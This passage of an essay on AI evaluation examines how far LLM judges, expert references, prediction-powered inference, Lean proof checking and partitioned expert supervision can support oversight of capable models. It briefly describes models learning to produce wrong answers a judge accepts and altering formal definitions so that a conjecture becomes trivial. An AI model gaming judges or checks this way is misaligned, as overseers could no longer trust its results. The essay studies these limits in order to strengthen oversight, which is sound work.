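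Errors on this scale could cancel the benefit of giving a judge expert-written references. By the rough calculation in the previous section, references help only if more than 62.5% of them are sound. Before the correction, 58% of FrontierMath's problems were free of known errors, or about 67% if only the fatal errors count. The comparison is loose because the 62.5% figure came from finance questions and some of the revisions may have left the answer unchanged.

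### Do errors rise with difficulty?

The evidence doesn't settle whether harder questions have more wrong answers in the key, though it seems natural that they would. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers, or about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The estimate rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement. These figures come from the organisers' own audits, and disagreement isn't the same as error. FrontierMath's 42% counts problems that Epoch revised or removed, so it measures something different from the *Humanity's Last Exam* estimates.

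The Leipzig questions also don't fit a simple pattern in which harder questions need more corrections. They are research-level, while much of FrontierMath is at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. Yet audits after collection led to at most 19 revisions, corrections and removals among roughly 100 Leipzig questions. Perhaps the Leipzig authors were more careful, or perhaps Epoch's reviewers checked more thoroughly.

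There is also a reason to expect more errors in hard benchmarks even if authors make no more mistakes on hard questions. Many projects keep only the questions that models get "wrong", and a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key looks as if it has failed. Suppose a share $e$ of the submitted keys is wrong, and models correctly answer a share $s$ of the questions with sound keys. If every question with a wrong key passes the filter, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

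$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and the filter removes every question where a model's answer matches the key. If models can answer 80% of the sound questions, 21% of the remaining keys are wrong. If models can answer 95%, 51% are wrong, even though the authors are just as careful as before. Human review after the filter should remove many of these errors, and the filter itself will remove some when a model makes the same mistake as the author. But checking still becomes more important, and presumably more expensive, as models get better.

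### Replacing questions that models have learned

References also become less useful over time. Once every model can answer a question correctly, the question no longer separates good models from bad ones and judges need the reference less, even though it is still correct.

The mathematicians took six weeks to assemble the Leipzig questions. In May 2026, the best model answered 44 of them in a single attempt. By 2 June, less than three weeks after submissions closed, there were only two questions no model had solved, though some models had made many attempts by then. In September, the best score on a single attempt was 91.

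Better mathematics accounts for only part of that rise. The September models could search the web and run code, unlike those in May. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 90 questions with code execution and 68 without it (at a slightly lower effort setting). The questions had also been public since June, and some of the research papers behind them had appeared. Stump and colleagues expect future scores to rise for the same reason.

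Keeping test problems secret slows their spread to developers and models, but it takes extra labour. When Epoch tested the system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), its staff entered the FrontierMath problems and collected the answers themselves so that the developers never saw them. Phan and colleagues keep a private test set to detect models that have merely learned the public questions. ATLAS instead describes a plan to release new problems regularly, which would make the expense a recurring one.

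### A budget

Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration, and takes an hour to write a question and its answer. Two other experts then spend an hour each checking it, and the project rejects 20% of what it receives. The cost of each accepted reference is

$$\frac{\$100 \times (1 + 2)}{1 - 0.2} = \$375$$

| | Each reference | 160 references | 10,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|
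| Writing only | $100 | $16,000 | $1 million |
| With two reviewers | $300 | $48,000 | $3 million |
| With 20% rejected as well | $375 | $60,000 | $3.75 million |

This estimate is too high for questions like the finance ones, because the hour spent on each already included checking, but too low for harder questions. If a project rejected 80% of its submissions, which is closer to the rejection rate for the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam*, each accepted reference would cost $1,500.

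The hours spent on each question affect the cost even more than rejections do. Epoch describes the hardest tier of FrontierMath as short research projects by professors and postdocs. Suppose such a question takes 40 hours to write, each reviewer needs 20 hours, and 20% of questions are rejected. Each accepted reference then takes 100 hours and costs $10,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $100 million.

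### Benchmarks, training and deployment

A benchmark needs a fixed number of references and can reuse them for every new model. If 50 models each answer 160 questions, a set of references that cost $60,000 supports 8,000 verdicts at $7.50 each, plus the small cost of running the judge.

Developers can also reuse references in training. If a model attempts the same question 100 times and a judge grades each attempt, a $375 reference costs $3.75 per verdict. But the question is then no longer a fair test of that model, and once the model answers it reliably, further attempts teach it little. A developer that keeps training better models therefore needs a steady supply of new, harder questions.

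Deployment is the worst case because users ask new questions that have no references yet. An expert who writes a reference for a user's question has already answered it, so the user could have that answer instead of the model's. References make sense here only for auditing a sample. A service that received a million questions a day and audited one in a thousand would need 1,000 references a day, which at $375 each would cost about $137 million a year. Statistical methods can reduce the number of expert labels needed, but not to zero.

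### Money, people and time

A large AI developer might reasonably reply that these sums are small. If a training run costs $500 million (another illustrative figure), 10,000 checked references at $375 each add less than 1% to the cost. Even the research-level set adds only 20%, and a developer might well pay that for more reliable grading. On this view, the cost of expert references is mainly a problem for universities and small companies.

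I think this is right about money, at least for questions an ordinary professional can answer in an hour. The 10,000 references would take 37,500 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 21 people. A large company could hire them without much trouble.

This argument is less convincing for research-level questions. Those 10,000 references would take a million hours, or a year's work from roughly 550 people, all specialists in the right subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* had nearly 1,000 contributors across all its subjects, but they wrote a few questions each rather than working full-time for a year. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes a question so specialised that most mathematicians couldn't understand it. Perhaps only a handful of people in the world could write the answer to a question like that, and a project also needs someone else to check it.

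Higher pay would help somewhat. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that many mathematicians left for private AI companies in 2026, so developers can evidently attract experts. But hiring them mostly moves existing experts around. Training a new specialist takes years, while the models needed only a few months to answer most of the Leipzig questions.

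## How far a few expert labels can be stretched

If experts are too scarce to write a reference for every question, a small sample of their verdicts might be enough. An AI judge could grade 100,000 of a model's answers without references while experts grade a few hundred of them, and comparing their verdicts would show how far off the judge is on average. This comparison can correct the judge's average grade, but not its individual verdicts.

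The method removes the judge's bias. But when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, combining the expert labels with even unlimited AI verdicts gives an estimate no more precise than twice as many expert labels would give alone.

### Correcting the judge's average

The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct.

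1. The judge grades 20,000 answers and accepts 78% of them.
2. Experts grade another 200 answers from the same model and accept 70%. The judge grades the same 200 and accepts 80%, so it seems to be 10 points too generous.
3. The developer subtracts the 10 points from 78% and gets 68%.

The result is lower than the experts' 70% because the judge rated the 200 answers the experts labeled slightly higher than the other 20,000, which suggests that those 200 happened to be better than average.

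In symbols, let $s$ be an answer's true score (1 if correct, 0 if not) and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's verdict on it. With $N$ answers that only the judge has graded and $n$ that experts have graded too, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

However biased the judge is, this equals the model's true score on average, as long as the experts grade a random sample of the answers. Its variance is

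$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s}-s)}{n}$$

AI verdicts are cheap, so the developer can make $N$ large enough that the first term is negligible. The second term depends on the number of expert labels, and adding more AI verdicts does not shrink it.

The second term can even exceed $\text{Var}(s)/n$, the variance from using the expert labels alone, in which case using the judge makes the estimate worse. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full method above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ averages the expert labels without the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, so the developer can choose the one with the lowest variance.

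### What 84% agreement is worth

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. With the best weight and unlimited AI verdicts, $n$ expert labels are as good as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's verdicts. They also proved that no other unbiased method can beat this when scores are binary and the experts grade a random sample. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

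Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| **Incorrect** | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| **Total** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 765 + 75 = 840 answers, so its agreement with the truth is 84%. It accepts 84% of answers when 85% are correct, so its bias is only one point. Most people would be happy with such a judge. But

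$$\rho^2 = \frac{(0.765 - 0.85 \times 0.84)^2}{0.85 \times 0.15 \times 0.84 \times 0.16} \approx 0.15$$

and 1,000 expert labels are therefore worth about 1,180. Most of that gain comes early. With 10,000 AI verdicts the labels are already worth 1,160, and an infinite number would add only another 20 or so. Without the weight the result is worse still, because full correction would make 1,000 labels worth only about 800. The best weight here is 0.38.

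The judge's 84% agreement with the truth is slightly lower than the 85% it would get by accepting every answer. The expert labels are meant to show how many answers are wrong, and this judge helps little with that because it misses half of the wrong answers and more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

Low bias doesn't show that a judge will save expert labels either. Dorner and colleagues show that at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, a judge can have no bias and still save no labels. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random has zero bias and 82% agreement, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. The developer can't make use of the zero bias either, because discovering it takes expert labels.

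### The factor of two

The main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they grade. Let $b$ be the model's true score and $A$ the judge's agreement with the truth. If

$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

then $\rho^2 \le 0.5$, so the expert labels are worth at most twice their number.

To prove this, Dorner and colleagues hold $A$ and $b$ fixed and vary the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The correlation is strongest at one of the two extremes. If the judge rejects none of the wrong answers, $\rho^2$ is at most 1/9. If it rejects all of them, the highest values occur when $A = b$, where

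$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{2b}$$

This gets closer and closer to 1/2 as the model approaches perfection.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge never accepts a wrong answer, so all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. It then accepts 800 answers, all correct, and rejects 200, of which 100 are wrong and 100 are correct. Each rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and only experts can tell which. Even in this best case, expert labels combined with the judge are worth only 1.8 times as many labels used alone.

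The condition compares the judge's accuracy at grading, $A$, with the model's accuracy at answering. The comparison is easy on yes/no questions if the judge answers the question itself and marks any other answer wrong, because $A$ then equals the judge's own accuracy at answering. With more than two options, $A$ can be higher, since a judge with the wrong answer still correctly rejects a different wrong answer. For open-ended work, accuracy at grading and accuracy at answering have no fixed relation, and the theorem only suits tasks where judging is about as hard as answering.

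The theorem's limit can also apply to very hard tests, where the model scores below 50% and the original condition can't hold. Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" changes neither the agreement nor $\rho^2$, so the same limit applies whenever $A$ lies between 0.5 and $1-b$. For example, if a model gets 30% of the questions right, a judge with 65% agreement can at most double the labels.

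The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes at least $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model (with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and $A$ and $b$ both at least 0.5), each label can count for at most $2/\varepsilon$ labels. A judge with half the model's error rate could make each label count for at most four. For each label to count for ten, the judge would have to make no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model, and even then the tenfold gain would be possible but not guaranteed.

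### MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues then measured the correlation on real benchmarks, starting with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took model answers from a public leaderboard and replaced the official key with each judge's own answers. The best possible saving was below a factor of two, and in many cases well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. GPT-4 didn't reach two even when grading Llama 3 70B, which it outperformed.

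When GPT-4 judged two stronger models on MMLU, the savings factor stayed below two in each of the 57 subjects, even though a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. Letting the judge express doubt helped more. When Llama 3.1 405B gave each answer a probability instead of a yes or no, the factor rose throughout, slightly exceeding two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge. It was still below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

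If a judge only compares a candidate's answer with its own, it gains nothing from reading the candidate's reasoning, so MMLU can't show whether reading it would make judging easier. MT-Bench is more realistic in that respect. GPT-4 had read pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each, and Dorner and colleagues compared its choices with the majority vote of human experts. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never exceeded it.

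The MT-Bench result isn't a clean test of the theorem, though. GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time, and few of the six models can have won 85% of their comparisons, so the theorem's condition probably fails for most of them. Ordinary arithmetic explains the result just as well. For a model that wins half its comparisons, with errors equally common in both directions, 85% agreement gives $\rho = 0.7$ and a factor of 1.96. The experiments therefore show that savings above a factor of two were rare with judges from 2024, for more than one reason, but this might not hold for newer judges.

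### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

Developers often care less about a model's exact score than about which of two models is better. A constant bias would not affect that comparison, because it would shift both scores equally. But a weak judge tends to underrate the better models in particular.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks both against its own answers:

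| | True score | Matches with the judge's correct answers | Matches with its wrong answers | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 80 | 5 | 85 |

A model loses a point on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely whenever the questions have two options and every model is right wherever the judge is right. Expert labels would correct the two averages, but the judge would add almost nothing to the correction. In this situation, 1,000 expert labels combined with the judge can never give a more precise estimate than 1,125 expert labels alone.

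Real models don't improve so neatly. When Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged the ten best models on the MMLU leaderboard, it badly scrambled their order but didn't reverse it. To get close to the extreme case, the researchers had to simulate models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers and have GPT-4 grade the results.

The damage depends on which questions the judge gets wrong more than on how many. In another test, a simulated judge gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise a random wrong one, yet it ranked the models almost perfectly. Its mistakes were random, so they affected all the models alike, while GPT-4's fell on the questions where a better model would outscore the others.

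In the worst case, even a judge with high agreement can rank models in the wrong order. If all we know about a judge is that it agrees with the truth at a rate $A$ for every model, we can only be sure of the order of two models if their scores differ by more than $2(1-A)$. At 84% agreement that is 32 points, and leading models are often two or three points apart.

### Correcting noisy judges

An older way to correct a judge is to estimate its error rates and solve for the true score. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing, is

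$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\text{share accepted} + \text{share of wrong answers rejected} - 1}{J}$$

where $J$ is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. A perfect judge has $J = 1$ and a random one has $J = 0$. In the example with 84% agreement, $J$ is 0.4, and the formula gives (0.84 + 0.5 − 1)/0.4 = 0.85, which is correct. But dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any error in the other numbers.

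Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, with large samples and an imperfect judge, Rogan-Gladen always has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference, and that no method does better than PPI++ with its best weight when verdicts are binary. They then took human votes on Claude Opus 4 against three rivals, treated only 10% of the votes as known, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Rogan-Gladen's 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were nearly useless, at between 0.76 and 0.96 wide, while those from PPI++ were between 0.27 and 0.30 wide.

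The human votes alone would apparently have done as well as PPI++ did here with AI judges. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, so 10% is 41 to 49 labels. By the textbook formula, that many labels with no judge would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges were poor, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out a further problem: the best weight isn't known in advance, so the developer has to estimate it from the same few labels, even with infinitely many AI verdicts.

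Other results also indicate that judges help least with strong models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge beats expert labels alone only in some conditions, and that the advantage is largest when the model answers correctly about half the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which tests whether a model's failure rate is acceptably low, concludes that more capable models require more capable judges.

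Rogan-Gladen's one advantage is that if a judge's error rates are the same for every model, the developer can measure them once and needs no more labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
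|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate worse, and the true value fell well outside its confidence intervals. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the error rates for one model didn't fit the other. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the lead roughly threefold. The two models were almost level in mathematics, where the judges were better, and PPI++ put them within a point of each other. Biology was Fiedler's worst case, but it shows why a developer can't rely on last year's labels alone to evaluate this year's model and needs at least some new ones.

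It would be cheaper still to have no labels and simply collect more AI verdicts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why that fails when a judge compares answers in pairs. If it usually picks the more elaborate answer, then either elaborate answers really are better or the judge is a sucker for elaboration. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help at all. Ten or more trusted labels were enough to check whether a given correction for elaboration improved matters. (Showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version also works, because any difference in the verdicts must then come from the presentation.)

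The theorems of Dorner and colleagues cover only unbiased methods, so a method that tolerates a little bias might do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the expert labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then keeps the estimate within those ranges. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were few. Squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% cut is a useful but modest gain, equivalent to having about 43% more labels.

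### Where the limit doesn't apply

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to a judge that is better at grading than the model is at answering. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge agreed with humans on 88.3% of the answers, and the humans accepted 72.0% of them. Those figures imply a $\rho^2$ of about 0.57, so each human label would be worth about 2.3 labels used without the judge.

Correct references can put a judge in that position. In tests by Krumdick and colleagues, correct references raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions it couldn't answer. Kappa equals $\rho$ when the judge and the experts accept the same share of answers. If that roughly holds here, the value of each expert label rises from 1.03 to about 2.9. But a developer who has references for only a few hundred questions still has the weak judge for the rest.

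A more serious limitation for oversight is that all these methods estimate a model's average score. In the example with 84% agreement, a developer with enough labels can establish very precisely that 15% of the answers are wrong, but still not know which ones. Out of every thousand answers, 150 are wrong, and the judge still accepts 75 of them. That may be fine for choosing between two models, but it is much less reassuring if one wrong answer could do serious harm, or if the judge's verdicts are used as rewards in training, where the model can learn to produce whatever wrong answers the judge accepts.

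The methods also need some gold labels to start with. If people can neither solve a task nor check the answers, $n$ is zero, so doubling it adds no labels.

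## Whether a correct reference requires a human who can solve the task

Premise 2, that people can get a correct reference answer only for tasks humans can already solve, is false if taken literally. Computers and laboratories have supplied trustworthy answers to questions that nobody could answer. But people still had to do part of the work in each case, and that part limits where the method can be used.

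### A model writes the answer and experts check it

In 2019 the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture that they couldn't settle then or in several later attempts. Brian contributed it to FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, and an AI system solved it. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian plans to write up the solution for publication, so he could evidently recognise a correct answer that he hadn't been able to find himself.

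Krumdick and colleagues recommend this division of labour, but people could have answered the finance questions in their study. Brian's conjecture is a better test of premise 2 because the person who checked the answer had tried and failed to find it.

A checker has to follow the argument and know the field well enough to notice mistakes. OpenAI gave mathematicians a lot of this work in October 2026, when it released new results from an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems.

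Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after releasing them. A sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two, and OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. So people can find errors in proofs they didn't write, at least when they look closely. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

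Close reading takes a lot of labour. First Proof sets problems that their contributors have solved without publishing the proofs. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that thirty referees reviewed 39 AI submissions in the second round, with two or three referees for each. At two referees each, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 reports.

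Even the right experts may be unable to understand some proofs. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of the colleague's favourite problems, as Infobae also reports. OpenAI has since claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If nobody can tell whether such a proof is correct, a judge can't use it as a trusted reference, even if it has no mistakes.

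### Questions built from their answers

People can also start with the answer and build the question from it. Anyone who finds two large primes, multiplies them and publishes only the product has set a factoring problem and knows the solution without having factored anything. RSA Laboratories ran a public contest on this principle from 1991 to 2007, with cash prizes for recovering the primes.

Building a question from a known answer works wherever it is easier than solving the question. For example, a programmer can plant a bug in a working program and ask a model to find it. But the programmer also needs to know whether other answers are correct. A product of two primes has only one prime factorisation, so any other pair of primes is wrong. A program with a planted bug, however, may have a second bug that the programmer never noticed, and a judge whose reference names only the planted bug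 might reject a correct report of the second.

This method also can't provide references for the questions users bring, because it requires choosing the answer before writing the question. A doctor diagnosing a patient, for example, can't choose the disease first. Constructed questions are still useful for training models and testing judges.

### Answers that arrive later

People can get the answers to some questions just by waiting or taking a measurement. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins before laboratories publish the shapes they have measured. The laboratories can find a protein's shape by experiment, so they don't have to work it out from the chemical sequence, which is the hard part of the contest.

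Yang and colleagues describe a wider class of rewards that come from consequences, such as the outcome of a game or an observable change in a computer system. To use such an outcome as a gold answer, people have to word the question precisely enough for the outcome to settle it, and then record what happened. They don't need to explain why it happened. They do have to wait for the outcome. The highest tide at Rotterdam in 2060 will be easy to look up in 2061, but nobody can use it to grade a prediction now.

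Some questions remain unanswered even after the wait. If a company follows a model's advice to enter a new market, it learns how that went but not what would have happened if it had stayed out. Luck also makes outcomes hard to interpret. Suppose one adviser makes the right call 70% of the time and another 60%. After 100 independent decisions each, the 10-point gap in their success rates has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so the worse adviser could still come out ahead or level, and few companies make that many major strategic decisions in a decade.

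### Programs that check answers

Brian's conjecture belonged to a collection in which every problem comes with a computer program that tests proposed solutions. A solution to one of these problems, such as a graph with unusual properties, is hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a generator–verifier gap. The program can confirm a correct answer that nobody had found before, so once a model or person proposes one, it can be used as the gold answer.

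Here people have to write the checking program, which takes expert labour and can go wrong. Epoch AI describes the problems and their programs as labour-intensive to create. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI also waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the headline results.

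HorizonMath, another collection of this kind, accepts some formulas because they match a known number to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not a proof. Its computer check also relies partly on an AI judge, which rejects submissions that simply copy the number in.

A checking program can confirm that a proposed object works, but it usually can't show that no such object exists. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of its open problems have no solution of the required kind. More importantly, most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, which a program can't provide by testing examples.

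### Proof assistants

A proof assistant can check proofs of general statements if people can write the statement in its formal language. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

In September 2026 Epoch released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. All of them were open in August of that year. A model can resolve a conjecture by proving it or by proving its negation, so false conjectures are still useful problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the procedure:

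1. People settle on a formal statement of the conjecture. For 50 of the 68, this came from a public library of formalised problems. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, checked that each matched the original.
2. The model writes a proof in Lean, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.
3. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the agreed statement without adding assumptions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

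Without the third step, a model could change a definition until the conjecture became trivial, or prove a similar but easier statement. People still have to trust Lean's kernel, the checking program and the isolated environment where it runs, but they can reuse all three for every problem.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, including a problem from 1931 that is first on Bloom's list. As of 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release.

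These results are clear counterexamples to premise 2. Mathematicians had studied most of these problems for decades without solving them, yet the answers are now more certain than most answers experts write. No one had to understand the proofs to reach that certainty. Adamczewski and Bloom say they can be confident in Astra's five solutions, although mathematicians haven't yet properly digested them.

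### Checking what a formal proof has proved

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether every infinite set has some property, but the formal version accidentally covers every set. A model might disprove it with the set {1, 2}, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept the disproof, even though it doesn't answer the mathematician's question.

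Even without such a slip, the original question may be ambiguous. Problem 741 on Bloom's website uses the word "density", which roughly means the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, this share doesn't approach a single value as more numbers are counted, so mathematicians define density in several ways. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. The kernel can certify both results, but someone who understands the problem has to decide which one answers the original question.

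Checking the statement is usually much easier than finding the proof. A mathematician may need to read a few lines of definitions instead of hundreds of pages of argument. But the checker must still understand the question, and checking gets harder if models start to pose questions using concepts they invented.

A readable reference needs a further check. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with both a written paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the two don't correspond, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. But Lean's check covers only the code, so anyone who wants to use the paper as a reference still needs to check it.

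Many manuscripts have no certificate. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean proofs, and Sutherland worries about the others. Some of them may be hard to formalise. If an argument relies on standard results that Lean's mathematical library lacks, the model has to recreate those results first, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take more work than the argument itself.

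Even a certified proof may be an awkward reference for an AI judge. Astra proved one of the Erdős conjectures four times, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments. A judge comparing a new written proof with one of these might reject it just because it takes a different route. A new proof in Lean doesn't need a judge, because the kernel can check it directly.

### References from a stronger model

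A weak judge can use reference answers from a stronger model, as the judges in Shi and colleagues' study did with GPT-4o. If people had good reason to trust GPT-4o on those questions, they wouldn't need to be able to answer the questions themselves.

People need a reason to trust the stronger model's answers. They can test the model on questions with gold answers, but this only shows that it is reliable on questions somebody could already answer. Trusting it on harder questions requires assuming that its accuracy carries over. People can support that assumption with one of the other methods, for instance by checking a sample of its mathematical answers in Lean, but then they are relying on Lean, and the check only supports trusting the model on similar questions.

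Taking references from a stronger model also doesn't work for the strongest model, because there is no stronger one to write them. Different models may be strongest in different fields, so a specialised chemistry model could write references for judging a general model's chemistry. But judging the best available chemistry model would still require another source of references, especially for its answers to the hardest questions.

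### Experts who can each rule out one option

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses such judgments to estimate how often a model is right.

Suppose each question has $K$ options, exactly one of which is correct, and each option falls within a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick one option at random and ask its specialist whether it is the answer. A yes gives them an ordinary gold label, and a no rules out one option.

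Take the questions with a ruled-out option. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $r$ the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option. A model that answers correctly can't have picked that option, assuming the specialist was right. A model that answers incorrectly has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options. Since the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, the two coincide with probability $1/(K-1)$. Therefore

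$$r = \frac{1-A}{K-1}$$

and, rearranging,

$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,r$$

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. Out of 100 answers, the specialists have directly shown 10 to be wrong. The formula implies that another 20 are wrong, but it can't be used to identify them.

Each of these labels carries less information than a correct answer. To match the precision of $n$ ordinary labels, the organisers need

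$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$$

ruled-out options. In the example that is about 3.9 for each ordinary label. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71.

### How the estimator performed

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard multiple-choice benchmarks, using GPT-5-nano for the first three rows below and GPT-4.1-nano for the two mathematics rows. They compared 300 ordinary labels with 300 ruled-out options, or 120 of each for GPQA, and averaged three runs. The figures are percentages, with typical within-run standard errors after ±.

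| Benchmark | Accuracy on the full set | Estimate from ordinary labels | Estimate from ruled-out options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 |
| MATH | 44.2 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 |
| MATH, reasoning step by step | 83.9 | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 |

The ruled-out options gave estimates within about four points of the full-set accuracy, but with roughly two to three times the uncertainty of ordinary labels, which is about what the formula predicts. When the researchers combined both kinds of label, weighting each by its precision, the uncertainty fell below that of the ordinary labels alone.

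They also tried two datasets that are closer to divided expertise. In one, a model sorts medical abstracts by type of disease, and in the other, it uses a Japanese company's financial report to identify the company's industry from 16 options. Adding the ruled-out options reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 points on the medical abstracts. On the larger version of the company dataset, the standard error fell only from 2.9 to 2.6, although there were 15 ruled-out options for every ordinary label. Adding about a quarter more ordinary labels would have had the same effect.

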